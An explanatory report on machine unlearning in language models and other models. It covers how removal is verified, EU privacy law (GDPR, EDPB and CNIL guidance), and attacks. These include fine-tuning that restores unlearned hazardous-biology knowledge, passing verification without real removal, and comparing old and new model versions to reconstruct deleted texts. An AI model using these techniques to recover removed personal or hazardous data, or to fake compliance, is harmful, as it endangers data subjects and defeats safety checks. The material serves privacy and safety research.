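
Because retraining gives a different result each time, *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) compares an unlearned model with a distribution of retrained ones. Suppose a tester trains five reference models and the unlearned model relearns faster than all of them. Even with perfect removal, this would happen by chance one time in six. To bring that down to one in twenty, the tester needs 19 reference models.

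Even a perfect match applies only to the kinds of fine-tuning tested. For example, the single-weight model described earlier would pass a test that used only its sensitive example.

### When nobody can train a reference model

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) notes that retraining a modern language model for comparison takes too much computation, so most studies test unlearning on data the model has just learned through fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger warned that the results may not hold for pretraining data.

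A developer can plant facts in the training data before pretraining. For example, it could invent 2,000 people with random account numbers, add 1,000 of them chosen at random to the data, and hold out the rest. After unlearning the planted numbers, the developer fine-tunes the model on harmless text and compares the probabilities the model gives the two groups. If the planted numbers tend to be more probable, the model has kept a trace of them. The held-out numbers take the place of a reference model, because fluency, format and lucky guesses affect both groups equally.

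*Hubble* provides such material. Wei and colleagues pretrained pairs of models with 1 or 8 billion weights on 100 or 500 billion tokens. For one model in each pair, the training data also included planted book passages, biographies and test questions, each repeated up to 256 times. The other model can serve as an imperfect reference, because it lacks all the planted text and not just the part to be removed. It may therefore learn that part too slowly, which would make the unlearned model look worse than it is.

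Results for planted facts, or canaries, may not carry over to real ones. In *Hubble*, text planted only in the first quarter of training left no measurable memorization at the end, so an audit will find less memorization if the developer plants its canaries early. *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning* (2024) adds that checks based on planted samples can become less reliable after fine-tuning or pruning. If a fine-tuned model no longer outputs a canary, the fine-tuning may have hidden it.

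### Why output scores cannot prove forgetting

Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, prove that no score computed from a model's outputs can establish that the data are gone. They start with the original model and any unlearned model that passes the test. They then build a third model that contains the internal features of both, but with zero weights between the original's features and the output. The third model gives the same output as the unlearned one for every input, so it gets the same score, yet it still holds everything the original's features contained.

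A single training step can reconnect those features, because it changes each zero weight in proportion to the value of the feature behind it and the error at the output. The proof does not cover relearning tests, because they change the weights before checking the outputs.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also showed the problem in trained image classifiers. They marked 1% of the training pictures and gave them a wrong label, so that the mark controlled the model's answer. Depending on its type, the mark worked 77–100% of the time before any edit. Editing one layer reduced this to 1.5–7.8%. After an edit to the last layer, one training step on a small batch that included marked pictures brought the rate back to 76–100%. A model trained without the mark stayed at 1–2% after the same step.

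Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose comparing the internal layers of an unlearned model with those of several retrained ones. They tried 14 ways of making a classifier forget the digit 3, and almost all reduced its accuracy on that digit to 0.6% or less. None of the approximate methods matched the retrained models on every internal measurement. Some left more information about the digit than retraining would, and others removed more. This comparison is stricter than an output test, but it covers only the chosen measurements. They did not test language models.

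Their positive result concerns models computed by exact formulas from fixed features. To delete a record, they subtract its contribution from stored sums and recheck the few choices it could have changed. In all 2,400 deletion requests, the result matched retraining up to rounding error. The version whose features used no training images was only 49% accurate on CIFAR-10, so the method can't replace ordinary training.

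### Passing a test without removing anything

Different checks can disagree about the same model, so a dishonest developer can also publish only the ones its model passes, as Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*. Another option is to suppress exactly what the test looks for. Che and colleagues ran unlearning until two secrets passed as forgotten on a standard check, which prompted the model with a document's opening. One secret was largely gone, but a different prompt still extracted the other in 81–100% of attempts.

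Some checks are designed to catch dishonest developers. In one type, people plant marked records and later test whether the marks still affect the model. In another, an auditor repeats the retraining from a log the developer provides. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* that a developer can pass both kinds of check while preserving the influence of the deleted data.

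An auditor can make cheating harder by choosing the tests only after receiving the final weights and by keeping the planted records secret from the people doing the unlearning. For a retraining log, the auditor can require that a random number published beforehand determine the order of the data, so that the developer cannot pick convenient examples. The auditor still has to check that the released model is the one in the log.

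## What can be promised once the weights are public?

Suppose a developer trained a model on a blog post in which Anna describes her illness and gives her phone number, and she now asks the developer to remove the post's data from the model. The developer trained without differential privacy, so there is no existing bound on how much her post influenced the model. The developer's options depend on who has the weights. It may have kept them on its own servers, where customers can use the model and pay to fine-tune it, or it may have released them a year ago for anyone to download.

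### A model that stays on the developer's servers

The developer can replace a closed model for all its users at once. Customers' fine-tuned versions are harder to correct because they started from the old weights and so also depend on Anna's post.

The cleanest solution is to remove the post from the base model and then repeat each customer's fine-tuning on the corrected weights. If the removal is exact or certified, its guarantee also covers the new fine-tuned versions, because post-processing preserves it. Moving a customer's old adapter onto the corrected base does not give the same guarantee, because the customer trained the adapter on the old weights and it may have picked up traces of the post. However, retraining a large model for one request is very expensive, and no cheaper method with a proven guarantee works at that size.

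McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, tested a cheap alternative without a proof, which is to unlearn again after every fine-tuning. Their method, K-FADE, raises the model's error on the forget set, as gradient ascent does, but looks for the direction that least disturbs its other predictions. Each step is

θ ← θ + η · G⁻¹ · ∇L_F

where ∇L_F is the gradient of the error on the forget set and η is the step size. The matrix G estimates how sensitive the model's predictions on the retain set are to changes in the weights. If they are 100 times as sensitive in one direction as in another, multiplying by G⁻¹ makes the step in the sensitive direction 100 times shorter relative to the other. The full matrix is far too large to compute for a language model, so K-FADE uses an approximation for each layer. One to eight steps were then enough.

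K-FADE reduced the score of Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights, on hazardous biology questions from 64.3% to 30.1%. RMU and a third method, ELM, did about as well. McKinney and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned models for 200 steps on Wikipedia text, on harmless biology papers or on a small part of the forget set. No method resisted all three, and the models regained nearly all of the lost score. Wikipedia text alone fully restored the RMU and ELM models. K-FADE was more resistant to fine-tuning on Wikipedia, but not to fine-tuning on text about related subjects.

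The developer can store the change that unlearning made, u = θ_unlearned − θ_base, and add it to the fine-tuned weights:

θ_fine-tuned + u

Adding the update to a fine-tuned model takes one addition per weight and no training. It lowered the biology score again, even in models fine-tuned on the forget set itself, and K-FADE's update worked better than the other two methods' updates. A company that runs a fine-tuning service could therefore add the update after each job, before the customer can use the model.

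For Anna, this is suppression, repeated as often as necessary. McKinney and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, and they state that their setting does not cover people who withdraw permission to use their data. They tested the reapplied update on hazardous biology, not on personal records. Yu and colleagues found that the effect of unlearning depends on the order of earlier training, so one stored update may also fail on some customers' models. The developer also has to keep the update private, because the update was computed from Anna's post and anyone who has it can subtract it.

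An output filter is also more useful on a closed model, since users cannot remove it. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), guidance from the French data protection authority, recommends filtering with general rules that detect personal data rather than with a list of people who have objected. Such a list can change the model's answers in a way that reveals who is on it.

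### Old copies and their descendants

The developer can publish corrected weights, but this doesn't change the copies people already have. A model that somebody fine-tuned last year has the weights θ + d, where θ is the old base and d is the change from fine-tuning. Both θ and d may contain traces of Anna's post. A certificate for the corrected weights covers any model people build from them, but not models built from the old weights.

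The developer could publish u as a patch and ask people to add it to their own versions. This operation worked on McKinney and colleagues' servers, but here every holder would have to cooperate, and anyone could undo it. The patch would not work on a distilled student with a different design, and rounding could cancel most of it in a quantized model. If only half of a merged model's weights descend from the old base, the model would need only half of the patch. Adapters are easier because a user can attach one to the corrected base, though the adapter may still hold traces of its own.

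Someone also has to find the derived models. Berkouk and Charles, two CNIL researchers, explain in *Open source AI project* (2025) that personal data in one model's training set is likely to pass to models derived from it, and then to models derived from those. They proposed a family tree of the models on Hugging Face so that people could exercise their rights. CNIL released the resulting tool, Genmod, in November 2025. Since an August 2026 update, it refreshes its data weekly and can search all of a model's descendants in about twenty seconds (CNIL, *AI*, 2026). Genmod can show Anna where her data may have gone, but it relies on public information from Hugging Face, where most models have no documented parentage.

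### What two versions reveal together

Publishing a corrected version can even make Anna's post easier to recover. Suppose a published "model" is the average income of 101 people, $40,000. One person withdraws, and the new average is $39,950. Anyone with both figures can calculate that person's exact income, 101 × 40,000 − 100 × 39,950 = $45,000.

Linear regression is nearly as exposed. Let β be the weights before the removal of a record with features x and outcome y, and β′ the weights after retraining without it. Let A′ be the sum of x·xᵀ over the remaining records. Then

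A′ · (β − β′) = r · x

where r = y − xᵀβ is the old model's error on the removed record. An attacker who can estimate A′ from similar data therefore gets r · x. Regressions usually include a feature that is always 1, and its entry in the result is r. Dividing by r gives x, and y follows. *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (2024) achieved nearly perfect reconstructions for linear regression, and good ones for some more complex models. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022) shows that a nearest-neighbour classifier can reveal a deleted record completely to someone who can only query both versions.

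The first such attack, in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020), was designed only to detect whether a record had been in the training data. It compared the probabilities that the two versions assigned to the record, and on five datasets it often outperformed ordinary membership inference, especially when the original model had not memorized much. It also worked when the developer deleted several records together or added new ones while deleting, so batching requests is not a reliable defence. A survey, *Machine Unlearning* (2024), lists some countermeasures, such as returning only the predicted label, but notes that a later attack succeeded with labels alone. Anyone with the weights can compute the probabilities, so differential privacy is the only defence in the survey that helps when the weights are public.

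For language models, the best evidence comes from Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, a paper also known as *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*. They fine-tuned two small models on a dataset, then repeated the fine-tuning from the same starting point without a tenth of it. This removal is exact for the fine-tuning data. Their attack has the first half of a deleted text and chooses each next token by the score

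log p_new + w · (log p_old − log p_new)

where p_old and p_new are the token's probabilities in the two versions and w is greater than 1. The score favours tokens that became less likely after the removal. Take w = 2, which makes the score equivalent to p_old² / p_new. Suppose the right token fell from 0.3 to 0.1 and a wrong one stayed at 0.4. The old version alone would pick the wrong token, but the combined values are 0.9 for the right one and 0.4 for the wrong one. The attack also ignores tokens that the old version considers very unlikely.

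The table gives the share of deleted texts whose second half the models reproduced in full, on three common unlearning benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Model | New version alone | Old version alone | Both versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MUSE | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| MUSE | Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| TOFU | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| TOFU | Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
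| WMDP | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| WMDP | Llama 2 7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

Removal worked well against people who had only the new version. But people who had kept the old version could extract the deleted texts more easily with both versions than with the old one alone, in some cases more than twice as successfully. The experiment favoured the attacker, because the two versions differed in little except the deleted texts. A real new release usually has other changes, which would probably hide some of the signal. The advantage of having both versions also shrank when the old one had memorized the texts more strongly.

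Certified removal, and even exact removal, protects Anna only against people who never had the old model, so these results don't contradict either guarantee. This limit also matters for closed models because, as Wu and colleagues point out, an attacker may have saved a model's probabilities before the removal.

If the developer had trained the old model with differential privacy at ε = 2 and then independently trained a new one without Anna's post, her bound for both models together would still be ε = 2, because only the first training used her post. But privacy losses add up for people whose records are in both versions. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) found that access to both versions also makes it easier to identify records that nobody asked to delete.

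### When European law treats a model as personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased, with exceptions. Anna's right covers the training dataset, and also the model unless it counts as anonymous. The main guidance on when a model counts as anonymous is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to make authorities apply the GDPR consistently.

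The Board considers a model anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood that somebody extracts their personal data directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the likelihood that somebody obtains it by querying the model, even by accident. Authorities have to take into account "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or another person. They should consider the cost and time required, other information the person may have, and the technology available, including how it is developing.

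Weights that pass as an internal tool may therefore fail as a public download. The EDPB contrasts a model that only employees can access with a public one, which an unknown number of people can attack in unknown ways. Its examples of attacks to test, such as membership inference and reconstruction, don't include fine-tuning, but the list is open-ended. Fine-tuning a small downloaded model costs little and is what many people download it for, so an authority would probably struggle to call it an unlikely means of attack. A developer who tested the released weights without fine-tuning them has therefore left out an obvious attack. The EDPB also accepts successful tests as evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested.

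The Board cites differential privacy in the Opinion as an example of a technique that may reduce or eliminate identifiability, but does not name an acceptable ε. VaultGemma's bound makes it very unlikely that anyone could extract a phone number that appears in only one training sequence. Nobody has settled the legal question of whether a bound that lets an attacker go from 50% to 88% certainty about membership is "insignificant".

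For models that are not anonymous, CNIL weighs the harm to the person against the cost to the developer. A public figure who asks to be removed from a large language model can generally expect a refusal, because retraining costs too much. Someone whose insurance settlement appears in a model's answers should be offered a solution. CNIL considers retraining the most effective response and accepts robust filters when retraining is disproportionate. After retraining, the developer should give users the new version and, if necessary, require them by contract to keep up to date. It should also encourage holders of earlier versions to delete or replace them, though when the weights are public, the developer often doesn't know who those holders are.

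CNIL advises developers to distribute the corrected version. This protects Anna against people who use only the latest release, but experiments by Wu and colleagues suggest that it also helps anyone who kept the old release to extract her data. A developer has to weigh both effects, and CNIL's guidance does not discuss the second.

### What has changed by late 2026

The biggest change concerns who must be able to identify a person for data to count as personal. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice endorsed a "relative" approach. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the same dataset can be personal data for one holder and anonymous for another. IDPC's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026), a notice from the Maltese authority, confirms that the EDPB took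 the ruling into account in its draft guidelines. If authorities apply this approach to weights, a company that can only query a well-protected model may not be handling Anna's data even though the developer is. The argument is much weaker for a company that has downloaded the weights, because it can run the extraction itself.

These guidelines are not final. The Board adopted them in draft on 7 July 2026, along with a second draft, EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which recommends filtering or anonymising personal data before training. The consultation ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). A developer who plans to publish weights can protect every version by leaving out Anna's post only before training.

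The European Commission has also proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the existing definition (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), but still have to negotiate with the European Parliament and the Commission.

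No court or authority seems to have ruled on whether a developer must get fine-tuned derivatives corrected. The closest guidance concerns the companies that use them. Under Opinion 28/2024, a company that deploys somebody else's model should check whether the developer used personal data unlawfully. CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) adds that everyone who handles or uses a model that is not anonymous has their own GDPR duties, including letting people exercise their rights. Anna may therefore have to send her request to each company that runs a derivative. CNIL had planned to publish recommendations on dividing these responsibilities, including for open-source models, in the second half of 2025, but its January 2026 guidance still described them as forthcoming.

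CNIL can require a developer to retrain or withdraw a model after a serious breach. If the weights are public, withdrawal stops new downloads from the developer's page but does not remove copies that already exist elsewhere.

### Promises the developer could keep

With a closed model, the developer could truthfully tell Anna that every version it runs is free of her post if it had retrained the base model without the post and repeated the customers' fine-tuning. If it used K-FADE or a similar method instead, it could promise only to suppress the content, reapply the update after each fine-tuning and test the result. Either way, it could promise nothing about answers that people had saved earlier, or about student models that others had trained on those answers.

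Once the weights are public, the developer could promise a person who wants her post removed that it will leave the post out of future training and release a corrected version of the model. If the removal is exact or certified, the developer could also promise that nothing built solely from the corrected version will reveal more about the post than the certificate allows, as long as nobody involved uses the old weights. It could not promise that the post is gone from models already in circulation, or that the corrected version won't help someone who kept the old one learn about the post.

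A developer who trained with differential privacy before publishing the weights could promise Anna that no version, old or new, can reveal more than a stated amount about any one training sequence, unless whoever made that version had another source of the training data. She would not have to ask for this protection, but it would be weaker if her post appeared in several sequences.
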